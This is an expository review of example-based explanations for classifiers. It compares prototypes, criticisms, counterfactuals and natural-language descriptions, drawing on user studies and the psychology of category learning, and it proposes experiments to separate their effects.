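The experiment would have to vary closeness and typicality separately. Minimal edits are usually close and unusual, while prototypes are usually farther away and typical, so comparing only those two would not show which property mattered. If class B also had a member with a slant of 30, that member would be distant and unusual. A different query, near a crowded part of class B, could have a counterfactual that is close and typical. With all four combinations, researchers could tell whether people did badly because a counterfactual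 was far away or because it was unusual.

The questions should cover both the boundary and the class. In the example with slant and thickness, researchers could ask how the classifier would label a digit with a slant of 14 and a thickness of 11. Someone who had seen the minimal edit would probably give the right answer, class A, while someone who had seen the prototype might think that thick strokes put the digit in class B. Researchers could then ask which is more typical of class B, a digit with a slant of 15.6 and a thickness of 3 or one with a slant of 18 and a thickness of 11. The person who had seen the prototype should do better on this question.

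If one kind of counterfactual led to better answers on both questions, that would be a strong reason to prefer it in general. I expect close counterfactuals to be better for predicting what the classifier will do near the query, and typical ones to be better for recognising the other class. In that case, a system could show the closest counterfactual beside a prototype of the other class and label each one, so that viewers don't assume every difference between the query and the prototype is a cause of the prediction.

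## Which kind of example helps people understand a classifier

It is hard to tell from experiments on people whether prototypes or counterfactuals explain a classifier better, because researchers measure different things. Some ask participants to predict the classifier's answers, while others ask them how well they think they understand it. An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

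### What the studies measure

In an earlier example, a classifier with its boundary at a slant of 11.5 wrongly put the 5 with a slant of 14 in class B. After showing people an explanation of this classifier, a researcher could ask about that digit in several ways:

| Outcome | Question | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | How will the classifier label this digit? | Class B |
| Learning the domain | Which class does this digit really belong to? | Class A |
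| Satisfaction | Did the explanation help you understand? | A matter of opinion |
| Trust when the model is wrong | The classifier says class B. Do you accept that? | No |

Someone who has learned a lot about 5s but nothing about this classifier will correctly say that the digit belongs to class A and wrongly expect the classifier to agree. When a classifier is nearly always right, people can predict most of its answers just by knowing the subject, so good predictions may not show that they understand the classifier.

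Researchers call the prediction task forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also uses counterfactual simulation, in which a person changes one attribute of a case to get a different answer from the AI. The second task seems harder. In work by Lucic and others that Delaney and colleagues review, people were less accurate at making such a change than at predicting an outcome.

It also matters whether people can still see the explanation when they answer, because they may be able to read the answer off it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations while learning but not during the test, so their scores reflected what they had learned.

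People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they have learned from it. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 non-experts counterfactuals through one of three interfaces. Participants with no control over how the program generated them rated their own understanding highest, but the three groups did equally well when tested.

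Examples can raise people's trust in a classifier even when it is wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants who were shown similar past cases as explanations judged the classifier's errors to be more correct. That judgment may be fair if a 5 misread as a 3 does look like many 3s. But examples that make an error look reasonable will not help a clerk who is supposed to catch misread forms.

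Whether rules or examples work better can depend on the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists one in which rules did better than examples on trust when people were making decisions. Examples did better in a proxy task, a simplified stand-in such as predicting the AI's answer.

### Direct comparisons of the two kinds of example

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports the largest comparison, in which 1,150 players of the online drawing game Quick, Draw! saw drawings from the network's training set as explanations. Someone who had tried to draw an avocado might see other people's avocados, or similar-looking drawings from other classes, such as pears and potatoes. The players then rated how well they understood the system and how capable they thought it was.

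When the network recognised the drawing, the explanations had no effect. When it failed, players who saw drawings from the class they were trying to draw felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Drawings from other classes did not always improve these ratings. Cai and colleagues suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. Delaney and colleagues add that players could see drawings from three other classes at once, which may also have weakened the effect.

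These results concern only how well players felt they understood the network, because the researchers did not test whether players could predict its answers. A higher opinion of the network's ability just after it has failed is also not clearly an improvement. A player who discovers that the network confuses avocados with potatoes has learned something true about it, and may rate it lower for that reason.

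The two kinds of drawing also do not correspond neatly to prototypes and counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues treat the pears and potatoes as counterfactuals because the player was drawing something else. But if the network classified the drawing as a pear, an avocado would be a real case from a different class, so it could also serve as a counterfactual. The avocados help answer "why not an avocado?", which is probably what a disappointed player wants to know. The study may therefore support showing people examples of the alternative they have in mind as much as it supports showing them typical members of a class.

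#### Predicting a time-series classifier

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output. The three models classified time series, which are sequences of measurements over time, such as a household's power use over 24 hours. One model distinguished winter days from summer days in Italian power data. The other two distinguished weekends from weekdays, one using pedestrian counts from a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown and the other using power demand at a car-charging station.

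The 65 volunteers were students and researchers in informatics, randomly divided into three groups. The first group saw three prototypes of each class, which were real series chosen with k-medoids. The second saw the same six prototypes, each with a counterfactual that a program had made by adapting a nearby real series from the other class. The third could also change any point in a prototype and watch the classification and the counterfactual update.

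Everyone then saw ten randomly selected real series from a data set and guessed how the classifier had labelled each one. They could not look back at the examples. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Data set | Prototypes | Prototypes and counterfactuals | Both, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 65.9% | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Pedestrians | 79.4% | 81.3% | 76.2% |
| Car charging | 65.3% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
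| All three | 70.2% | 65.9% | 64.0% |

The group with the least information had the highest overall score, but the paper reports no significance test, and the prototype group had only about 17 people. Håvardstun and colleagues give a spread of 14 points for the prototype group and 20 for the group with counterfactuals. If these are standard deviations across people, the gap of 4.3 points is about 0.7 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

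Most of the gap comes from the car-charging data, where the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Always answering "weekday" would have been right for about 74% of the series. Participants may have struggled to find a pattern in such an erratic classifier. On the other two data sets, participants averaged 72.7% with prototypes alone and 71.6% with counterfactuals added. The study is therefore weak evidence that counterfactuals do harm, though it gives no sign that they helped.

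Håvardstun and colleagues offer several explanations. Non-experts may not know how to use the extra information. Prototypes may also suggest a rough rule that works for most cases, which people abandon once they discover exceptions. For the pedestrian data, participants most often mentioned the rule that a sharp dip at the start of the series meant one class. All three groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, so the groups with more to look at had less time for each item.

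The choice of test cases probably favoured prototypes too, because counterfactuals give information about the boundary and most randomly selected series may lie far from it. Since every group saw prototypes, the study cannot show how well people would have done with counterfactuals alone or with no examples.

#### Loan decisions

More recently, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. The help they received ranged from none to an AI's prediction with examples, rules, counterfactuals or information about the important features.

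Participants found counterfactuals less understandable, but counterfactuals improved the overall accuracy of their decisions. Cau and Spano describe this gain more cautiously in their introduction, as a potential one. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals also followed it more often and reported less mental effort. So an explanation that people rate poorly may still be useful. But someone can make better decisions by following a good AI without knowing how it works.

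As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment comparing MMD-critic's examples with counterfactuals for teaching people about a classifier. The MMD-critic pilot and the crowd workers' test with news articles measured how well people learned the domain.

### Counterfactuals compared with no explanation

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested counterfactuals without prototypes, using a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. The 127 participants first saw the app's decisions with counterfactuals, causal explanations or plain descriptions. For example, they might read that a driver would have been under the limit with two fewer drinks (a counterfactual), or that the driver was over the limit because of the number of drinks (a causal explanation). They then predicted the app's decisions for new drivers.

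People who had seen counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who had seen plain descriptions. It is less clear whether counterfactuals also did better than causal explanations. Delaney and colleagues say they did, but a later literature review cites the same study both for and against an objective benefit. Warren and colleagues themselves mention a reason to doubt a large advantage. People reflecting on an imagined bad event come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts, perhaps because a causal explanation does not require thinking about more than one possibility.

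Van der Waa and others (2021) got a less favourable result with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes about insulin. According to Delaney and colleagues, neither counterfactuals nor examples helped people predict the correct outcome better than no explanation did. Participants also followed the app's advice when it was wrong. According to Warren and colleagues' review, contrastive rules did help participants identify the feature that decided the advice, and worked better than contrastive examples. But to predict the next case, a person also needs to know where the threshold for that feature lies.

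#### Points and ranges

A counterfactual can give a range of changes instead of a single one. For the digit with a slant of 14 and a boundary at 15.5, a point counterfactual might be a slant of 15.6, while an interval counterfactual might be any slant from 15.6 to 18. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an online study of house prices. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, importance scores for each feature, or no explanation. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a price €50,000 lower.

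Participants did three tasks:

1. They estimated the true price of 20 houses while looking at the AI's prediction and the explanation. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly better than those of the group with no explanation.
2. They estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction for another 20 houses, seeing the answers and the explanation only afterwards. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate.
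3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations are superior to the other kinds, but their results support a weaker claim because the differences between the kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. The improvement in estimates in the first task was just significant for the interval group and just short of significance for the point group (p = 0.079), which does not show that intervals work better.

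The researchers also treat the first task as a measure of how well people understand the model, although participants were estimating the true price and could see the AI's answer. The second task measured understanding more directly, and intervals did not significantly improve results on it. Participants generally made smaller errors when they relied on the AI than when they relied on themselves, so the interval group's greater reliance was probably sensible. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so they did not test whether people would have relied less on a less accurate one.

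VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, provide better evidence for ranges because they compared ranges directly with points. They gave 252 people explanations of refused loan applications and asked twelve questions about the decision system. People who saw ranges answered significantly more accurately, felt they understood better and were more confident. Participants' sense of their own understanding predicted their accuracy, unlike the ratings in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment.

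### Automatic scores and human ratings

Testing on people is slow, so researchers often judge counterfactuals by automatic scores, such as the number of features they change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these scores with people's ratings. The study used Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype-guided method to produce counterfactuals for data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Then 167 people rated 85 of the counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

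Only one of the seven scores, the trust score, correlated significantly with the combined rating across all the data (r = 0.307). It divides a counterfactual's average distance to the nearest cases of any other class by its average distance to the nearest cases of its new class. A high score means the counterfactual lies well inside its new class. With three neighbours from each class, a minimal edit to a slant of 15.54 in the running example would score about 2.1, while the class B prototype at 18 would score 11.5.

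The other six scores, including the number of changed features and the size of the change, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. The researchers also could not reliably predict the ratings by combining several scores.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, a positive correlation means that ratings got worse as the score rose. The correlations would be equally weak either way, so the main conclusion would not change.

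The study had enough data to detect only large effects within each data set, and all the counterfactuals came from one method. More varied counterfactuals might have produced stronger correlations. But even a score that matched the ratings perfectly would measure what people think of a counterfactual, not whether it helps them predict the classifier's output.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the tasks they used. In Röber and colleagues' study, intervals helped participants when they could see the AI's prediction and the explanation, but not when they had to predict the AI's answer themselves. The same people did both tasks, so the difference cannot come from having different participants. This pattern also fits Cau and Spano's finding that counterfactuals helped with loan decisions, and the Bergen finding that they did not help people predict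 a model's output from memory. Kuhl and colleagues' Alien Zoo study showed a similar split between scoring well and knowing which plants mattered.

The type of data also matters. In the Bergen study, average accuracy varied more across data sets (58.4% to 79.0%) than across kinds of explanation (64.0% to 70.2%). Warren and colleagues found that people understood explanations referring to categorical features, which have a few distinct values, better than those referring to continuous features such as weight. People can remember that an answer changes from "no" to "yes", but it is harder to learn from single cases the exact point at which a quantity becomes too large.

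Evidence on counterfactuals for images is scarce. Delaney and colleagues describe a test by Goyal and others in which 26 people learned to identify birds. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactuals that highlighted the relevant part of the bird, 74.3% with ordinary highlighting and 71.1% with no explanation, but these differences were not significant by the usual standard. Results from tables of loan data may not apply to handwritten digits, where a viewer has to find what changed before learning from it.

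The number of examples may also matter. VanNostrand and colleagues and Kölmel and colleagues both cite loan-application research by Bove and others, in which people understood more after seeing several counterfactuals than after seeing one. Ranges may work for the same reason, since each range covers many possible counterfactuals. But the Bergen participants who saw twelve time series did no better than those who saw six. How much people can take in may matter more than how many examples they see, since each added time series is a whole curve to compare with the others, while a range adds only a second number for each feature.

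Expertise probably matters too, but these studies provide little evidence about it. The Bergen participants knew about computing but were not necessarily experts on household power. Håvardstun and colleagues cite work by Ford and Keane in which examples helped non-experts make correct judgments, but people had great difficulty with misclassifications in an unfamiliar domain. An expert can recognise an odd case without help, whereas a beginner may need to see prototypes before they can understand a counterfactual. To test this, researchers would have to give the same examples to experts and beginners.

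The evidence is strongest that the task and the type of data affect which kind of example helps, because several studies found different results when one of these changed within the same experiment. The evidence does not support a general ranking of prototypes and counterfactuals.

### A study that could decide between them

A better comparison would give everyone the same number of images and the same amount of time. A counterfactual needs its query beside it, so each pair should count as two images. With a limit of twelve images, the groups could be:

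| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Prototypes | 12 prototypes |
| Prototypes with edits | 6 prototypes, each with a minimal edit |
| Random cases with edits | 6 random cases, each with a minimal edit |
| Random cases | 12 random cases |
| No examples | Only the instructions |

MMD-critic would choose the prototypes from the cases that the classifier assigns to each class. Comparing the top two groups would show whether people learn more from six counterfactuals than from six further prototypes. The Bergen study could not test this because it added counterfactuals without removing anything. Comparing these groups with the random cases would show whether careful selection helps at all.

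All groups would learn about the same classifier, which should make a consistent mistake, such as reading heavily slanted 5s as another digit. Without such a mistake, participants could do well by using what they already know about digits. As in the proposed experiment on close and typical counterfactuals, participants would answer two sets of questions with the examples hidden.

For questions about single cases, participants would predict the classifier's label for ordinary digits, digits near the boundary and digits it gets wrong, and would edit a digit to change its label. For questions about the class, they would estimate what share of the classifier's 5s have a heavy slant, or choose which of two sets of images looks more like the digits it calls 5s. In a separate part of the test, they would see some of the classifier's answers, including wrong ones, and decide whether to accept them.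 They would rate their satisfaction last, so that the ratings could not influence their other answers.

The study would need many more people than the Bergen experiment. If scores varied as much between people as they seem to have there, researchers would need about 250 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.3 points at the usual 5% significance level. With five groups, that is about 1,250 people, slightly more than took part in the drawing-game study.

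If the group that saw only prototypes did best on both sets of questions, there would be a strong case that prototypes are the better explanation. If that group did best on questions about the class, but people who saw edits did best near the boundary, the choice would depend on what the user needs to know. If the group that saw prototypes with edits came close to the best score on both sets, that would favour showing the two together even when space is limited.

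## How selected examples compare with the summaries people form

When the images are hidden, people have to answer questions from memory. They may remember a blend of the images, a few individual images, or a phrase such as "flat top, round belly". A reviewer of MMD-critic advised Kim and colleagues to consult the psychology of category learning, which has several accounts of what people remember. These accounts differ on what viewers would retain from a set of prototypes and criticisms.

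### An average that nobody saw

In an experiment by Posner and Keele (1968), people learned to sort distorted copies of a few original patterns. They never saw the originals during training, yet afterwards they classified the originals more easily than other new patterns from the same classes. Posner and Keele concluded that people abstract information about the original from the stored copies very efficiently. People who had learned from more varied copies were also better at classifying heavily distorted new ones.

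A prototype in the psychological sense is a central tendency, which for class A would be the mean slant, 6.2 degrees. MMD-critic cannot return it, because it selects only real cases and no member has a slant between 3 and 8 degrees. Someone who remembered the class by its average would therefore picture a 5 that none of its writers produced. Under the kernel exp(−d²/2), a digit with a slant of 6.2 degrees has an average similarity to class A of 0.035, compared with 0.369 for the member at 2 degrees.

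### Family resemblance

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) examined what makes one member of an everyday category seem more typical than another. They gave 400 students the names of objects from six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, and a minute and a half to list each object's attributes. An attribute's weight was how many of the category's 20 objects had it. An object's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights.

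The scores closely matched other people's ratings of how well each object fitted their idea or image of the category, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. No category had more than one attribute that all 20 objects shared.

This score is a kernel sum in disguise. Suppose that three 5s have these attributes:

| Digit | Attributes | Family resemblance score |
|---|---|---|
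| First | flat top, round belly, upright | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Second | flat top, round belly, slanted | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Third | flat top, open belly, upright | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |

We can get the same scores by counting the attributes each digit shares with every digit in the set, including itself. The first digit shares three with itself, two with the second and two with the third, for a total of 7. So if the kernel is the number of shared attributes, the family resemblance score is the summed similarity that MMD-critic computes in its first step. But with this kernel, MMD compares only how often each attribute occurs, not which attributes occur together.

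Rosch and Mervis also found that the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and none. Students often insisted that all members of a category shared many attributes, even when they could not name one without exceptions. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and those examples do have a lot in common. This supports the case for showing criticisms too, because a display of prototypes alone might create the same illusion, although Rosch and Mervis did not test such displays.

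In the other half of their hypothesis, Rosch and Mervis expected typical members of natural categories to be distinct from rival categories as well, because categories tend to form around clusters of attributes that set them apart. When 400 different students wrote down three categories for each object, the more typical objects belonged more clearly to one category (correlations of 0.67 to 0.83). Handwritten digits may not follow this pattern, since the most common form of a 5 in someone's handwriting may also be the one that looks most like an S.

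### Remembered cases

People may not need to store an average of a class to classify new items. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, propose that people classify a new item by recalling specific earlier items that resemble it. They accept that people may also know general facts about a class, but assume that people don't use these facts to classify the item.

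Theories based on remembered cases had to explain why people do so well on originals they have never seen. Class A shows how remembered cases can produce this result. With a kernel width of 5, the unseen average, 6.2, has a mean similarity of 0.70 to the six members, while the best real member, 3, has 0.68. The average seems the most typical because it is moderately close to nearly every member.

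Remembered cases can also explain a second finding that seemed to favour a stored average. Over several days, people forget the patterns they trained on faster than they forget the originals. With a width of 5 again, forgetting the 5 at 14 removes 44% of that digit's summed similarity to the class, because most of that similarity came from the digit itself and its two nearest neighbours. The unseen average loses only 7%.

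Posner and Keele left open whether abstraction happens during learning or when a person first sees the prototype. Hintzman proposes that people store only traces of individual cases and work out abstract knowledge from them when they need it.

In Medin and Schaffer's theory, the similarities on separate features multiply, so one large difference can make the overall similarity low. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways but has low overall similarity because it is not alive. Multiplication also favours one close and one distant match over two moderate ones. If each mismatched feature halves the similarity, two stored cases with one and three mismatches have a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, while two cases with two mismatches each have a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The Gaussian kernel also multiplies similarities across features, since exp(−(a² + b²)/2) equals exp(−a²/2) times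 exp(−b²/2).

Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, and their theory fitted the results better than its rivals each time. However, many of the experiments that favour remembered cases have used only about four items per class and classes that are hard to tell apart, which makes memorising individual items both easy and useful. People may also change their approach as they learn. A clerk might remember individual digits in the first hour and have something closer to an average a year later.

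### Nosofsky's formula and the kernel average

Nosofsky (1986), in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*, extended the theory to features that vary continuously, such as slant. Leaving aside any general preference for one answer, the probability that a person puts item x in class J is:

P(J | x) = Σ s(x, j) over stored members of J / Σ s(x, k) over all stored items

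The similarity and the distance behind it are:

s(x, j) = exp(−dᵖ), with d = c (Σ wₘ |xₘ − jₘ|ʳ)^(1/r)

The number c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and p and r set the shape of the fall. Each weight wₘ is the share of attention the person gives feature m, and the weights sum to 1. With a single feature, p = r = 2 and c ≈ 0.71, s is the kernel exp(−d²/2) from the earlier sections.

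The numerator is then the summed similarity to class A, which was 2.213 for the member at 2 and 1.000 for the member at 14. Nosofsky's follow-up, *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, uses the same sum to account for recognition memory and explores it as a measure of typicality. By that measure, a person who judged similarity with the same kernel and remembered every case perfectly would find MMD-critic's first prototype the most typical.

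MMD-critic measures only typicality, whereas the formula also takes the other classes into account in its denominator. With class B at 17, 18 and 19, the member at 14 is the least typical of the 5 members of class A, but the formula still puts it in class A with a probability of 99%, because its similarities to the members of class B add up to only 0.011.

The other difference is attention, the weight given to each feature. If a person has to separate two classes that differ in slant, Nosofsky's theory lets the weight on slant grow and the weight on thickness shrink. In the earlier example with stroke thickness, moving all the attention to thickness would make the member with a slant of 8 the most typical. MMD-critic keeps the weights that the user built into the kernel, which may differ from the viewer's.

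Nosofsky's formula has nothing like MMD-critic's redundancy penalty, because a memory that stores every case has no need to avoid duplicates.

### What the theories predict about criticisms

The small MMD-critic pilot left open whether criticisms help, and the two accounts of memory imply different answers. Suppose a viewer sees prototypes 2 and 8 for class A and 17 and 18 for class B, then has to classify a digit with a slant of 14.

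A viewer who remembers the four cases will almost certainly say class B, because the digit is three degrees from 17 and six from 8. If the display also includes 14 as a criticism of class A, the same viewer will correctly say class A with a probability of 99%.

A viewer who remembers only averages gains nothing from the criticism. Without it, this viewer remembers class A as 5 and class B as 17.5, and puts the digit in class B. With it, the remembered average of class A rises to 8, which is still farther from 14 than 17.5 is, so the viewer still chooses class B. The criticism also makes the remembered average of class A less accurate, moving it from 1.2 below the true mean of 6.2 to 1.8 above it.

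Real viewers probably fall between these extremes, and a label such as "unusual" might stop them from blending a criticism into the average. The calculation suggests that criticisms will help most when the display is small and people can remember each item in it.

### Ideals

Some categories have best examples that are neither average nor common. In *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories*, Barsalou (1985) studied categories that people form to serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The best examples of diet foods have almost no calories. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories*, such an ideal matters because it serves the goal, even if few or no members of the category reach it. Later researchers found that ideals also affect which members of ordinary categories people consider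 typical. For instance, tree experts consider less weedy trees more typical.

People can also have goals for digits. A teacher who wants children to write 5s that nobody will misread has an ideal 5 in mind, perhaps one with no slant. MMD-critic would select a 5 like that only if many people wrote one. The rule that picks the example to which a classifier gives the highest probability comes closer, but that example is ideal by the classifier's scoring and may not match the teacher's ideal.

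### Memory that moves away from rivals

Ideals can form without culture or expertise. Davis and Love (2008), in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, produced them in a laboratory using blue rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a short vertical line along the base. The rectangles formed four categories, each centred on a different combination of 15 or 21 millimetres for the two features.

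The 188 students learned the categories by guessing and getting feedback. Some always chose between two categories that differed only in height, others between two that differed only in the position of the line, and the rest had choices that made both features matter. Each student then adjusted a rectangle on the screen until it looked like the average member of each category.

Students who had needed only one feature remembered the average as 1.74 millimetres farther from the rival category on that feature than it really was. The true averages were 6 millimetres apart, and the remembered ones were about 9.5 millimetres apart. On the feature they had not needed, students remembered the average as 0.74 millimetres closer to the rival than it was. When both features mattered, they remembered it as a little over 0.9 millimetres too far from the rivals on each. Students also rated the more extreme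 rectangles as more typical, mainly on the feature they had used.

Davis and Love explain the shift with a simple model of learning. The learner has a centre μ for each category, and an item x activates that centre by an amount a, which falls with distance along a Gaussian curve of width s. After feedback, the centre moves by:

change in μ = η (t − a) a (x − μ) / s²

η is the learning rate. The target t is 0 if the item belongs to another category, so (t − a) is negative and the centre moves away from the item. If the item belongs to the category and activates the centre too weakly, the centre moves towards it. Members of a rival category that come close enough to cause errors therefore keep pushing the centre outwards until it lies beyond the true average. The model predicts no shift on an unneeded feature, so it does not explain why the students' averages moved inwards there.

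The shift on the useful feature was about 0.72 of a category's standard deviation. A shift of the same relative size would move the remembered average of class A from 6.2 to about 2.8, away from class B. The rectangles were much simpler than digits, so this figure only illustrates how far a person's summary could depart from the data. Prototypes selected from class A alone would not move.

Davis and Love, in *Memory for category information is idealized through contrast with competing options*, extended the finding to energy sources and political categories. They report that simply changing the options people choose between can distort what they remember. According to *People likely to form extreme perceptions of reality while learning* (2010), the University of Texas at Austin's account of the research, people who compared coal with wind power overestimated how much coal plants pollute and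 underestimated how much wind plants do. Davis calls these caricatures disturbing because people may find them easier to process and more compelling than the truth.

Exaggeration can also be useful. When people make a decision by recalling only a few cases, an atypical one can mislead them. One model of memory predicts that people will classify more accurately after training on an idealised set of examples than on a faithful one. Rules that select examples to set a class apart, such as the difference of MMDs, produce something like an idealised set. But people who want an accurate idea of a class are likely to already exaggerate how it differs from other classes, and these rules would add to the distortion.

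Counterfactuals might have a similar effect, because each one puts two classes side by side. A person who sees many 5s turn into 3s may remember 5s as less like 3s than they are. No published study seems to have tested this.

### What people know that the examples leave out

| | MMD-critic's examples | A person's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | A matter of degree, from average similarity | A matter of degree, in ratings and speed of learning |
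| Exceptions | Appear as criticisms or low-frequency prototypes | Survive if the person remembers single cases |
| What it consists of | Real cases | Cases, an average, an ideal or words |
| Features that matter | Fixed in the kernel and invisible in the display | Shift with attention, and the person can often name them |
| Rival classes | No effect when selection uses one class | Can push the summary away from them |

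In *Abstraction and context*, Hampton lists three things that people store when they learn from experience: which features matter, which values of those features reliably guide action, and how much those values can vary. Someone learning which keys open a door might store that colour matters, that red and yellow keys work, and that any shade of red will do.

A set of prototypes contains examples of the second and third but leaves the viewer to work out the first. Prototypes 2, 8 and 14 differ in both slant and thickness, and the viewer can't tell from the images which difference to look at. People can also know why a class looks as it does, which is information MMD-critic doesn't have. For example, a clerk may know that the heavily slanted 5s come from one office where staff fill in forms standing up, and so expect other digits from that office to slant as well.

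### What a sentence adds

A sentence such as "5s have a flat top" names the feature directly. A sentence can also mention something absent, as in "a 5 has no closed loop", which is hard to show in an image. Sentences like these are short enough to remember and pass on. In Hintzman's theory, information people receive in words goes into the same memory store as the cases they have seen.

But a reader can't learn from the sentence how flat the top is, how many 5s are exceptions, or what the exceptions look like. People accept general statements like "birds fly" despite exceptions, so the reader may not think to ask. Three images show the exact curve of the belly and which kinds of top go with which kinds of belly, even if nobody has words for them. Unlike a sentence, a real image of a 5 also can't be false, though it may be unrepresentative.

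Anyone can test a sentence about a class by counting how often it is true. The table does this for classes A and B, using the stroke thicknesses from the earlier sections.

| Sentence | True of class A | True of class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a handwritten digit." | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "It slants less than 5 degrees." | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| "Its strokes are thinner than 9.5." | 83% | 0% | 83 points |
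| "It slants less than 15.5 degrees." | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The difference in the last column is closely related to MMD. If we score each digit 1 when the sentence is true of it and 0 when it is false, the difference is the gap between the two classes' average scores. The witness function maximizes the same kind of gap, so searching for the sentence with the largest difference means searching for a witness function that people can read.

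The third sentence separates the classes well, although the classifier in the example uses only slant. As with the sky behind the aeroplanes, a difference between two sets of inputs does not prove that the classifier relies on that difference, even if the sets come from its own predictions.

### Systems that write the sentence

Language models can now search for descriptions of how two collections of text differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell, Klein and colleagues, 2022) uses two models. One model reads samples from both collections and proposes descriptions that fit the first collection better than the second, such as "is military-related". The other checks how often each description is true in a larger sample, and the system ranks the descriptions by the result. On 54 pairs of collections that people had already described, a version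 of GPT-3 without special training produced a description similar to the human one 7% of the time, and the best version of the full system did so 76% of the time.

VisDiff, by Dunlap, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), does the same for images:

1. A model writes a caption for each image in a sample from both sets.
2. A language model reads the captions and proposes differences.
3. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, compares each proposal with the images.
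4. The system ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the two sets.

"Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language" tests its method, VisDiff, on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences, using a language model to judge whether VisDiff's answers match them. VisDiff also uses a language model to propose the differences from image captions, which is a weakness for a class like the 5s. If every caption reads "a handwritten number five", the model cannot tell that one set slants more than the other.

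Systems from 2025 put more weight on whether a description predicts something. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng, Garg and colleagues, trains a network to break texts into many simple features, keeps those that predict an outcome of interest, such as whether a headline attracts readers, and then uses a language model to describe each one. On real data, the paper reports about twice as many statistically significant findings as with rival methods. *VibeCheck* describes how the answers of two language models differ in style. In a comparison of Llama 3 and GPT-4, its descriptions predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time and which answer people preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases.

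These checks guard against different errors. Agreement with a known description shows that a system can find a difference when there is one, but a human description may mention only one of several real differences. Accurate predictions on new cases show that a sentence captures a real pattern. Classes A and B have nine members in total, so if 1,000 meaningless sentences were each true or false of each member at random, about two would be true of every member of class A and none in class B. A system that proposes many sentences and reports the best one can therefore look accurate on these members by luck. The checker is often a language model too, and it may apply "round belly" more loosely than a clerk would.

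### One class in every form

Suppose four people learn about class A in different ways, then answer the same questions from what they saw. They classify a new digit by the rule if they have one, and otherwise by the most similar example. They estimate proportions by counting the examples. The classifier uses only slant, with its boundary at 15.5.

| What the person saw | Share of class A below 5 degrees (truth: 50%) | Label for a slant of 13 (truth: class A) | Feature that decides |
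|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes 2 and 8, with 17 and 18 for class B | 50% | Class B | Not shown |
| The same prototypes, with 14 as a criticism | 50%, or 33% if they count the criticism | Class A | Not shown |
| A counterfactual that moves 14 to 15.54 | No information | Class A | Slant |
| "Class A slants less than 15.5 degrees." | No information | Class A | Slant |

The person who sees only prototypes has the best idea of how common each form is, but misjudges a case near the boundary. Adding the criticism corrects that error but makes the person's idea of how common each form is slightly less accurate. A caption giving the share of 5s near each prototype could fix this. People shown the counterfactual or the sentence reach the same two answers for different reasons. The counterfactual shows that a change in slant is enough for one digit, and the person has to assume that other digits behave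 the same way. The sentence states this as a general rule, which the person accepts only by trusting whoever wrote it.

The person who saw the prototypes and the criticism could also write their own summary of how the classes differ. They might notice that every class A example slants less than every class B example, and put the boundary at a slant somewhere between 14 and 17. They might equally notice that the class B examples have thicker strokes. To find out which summary describes the classifier, they would need to change one feature at a time and see whether the label changes.
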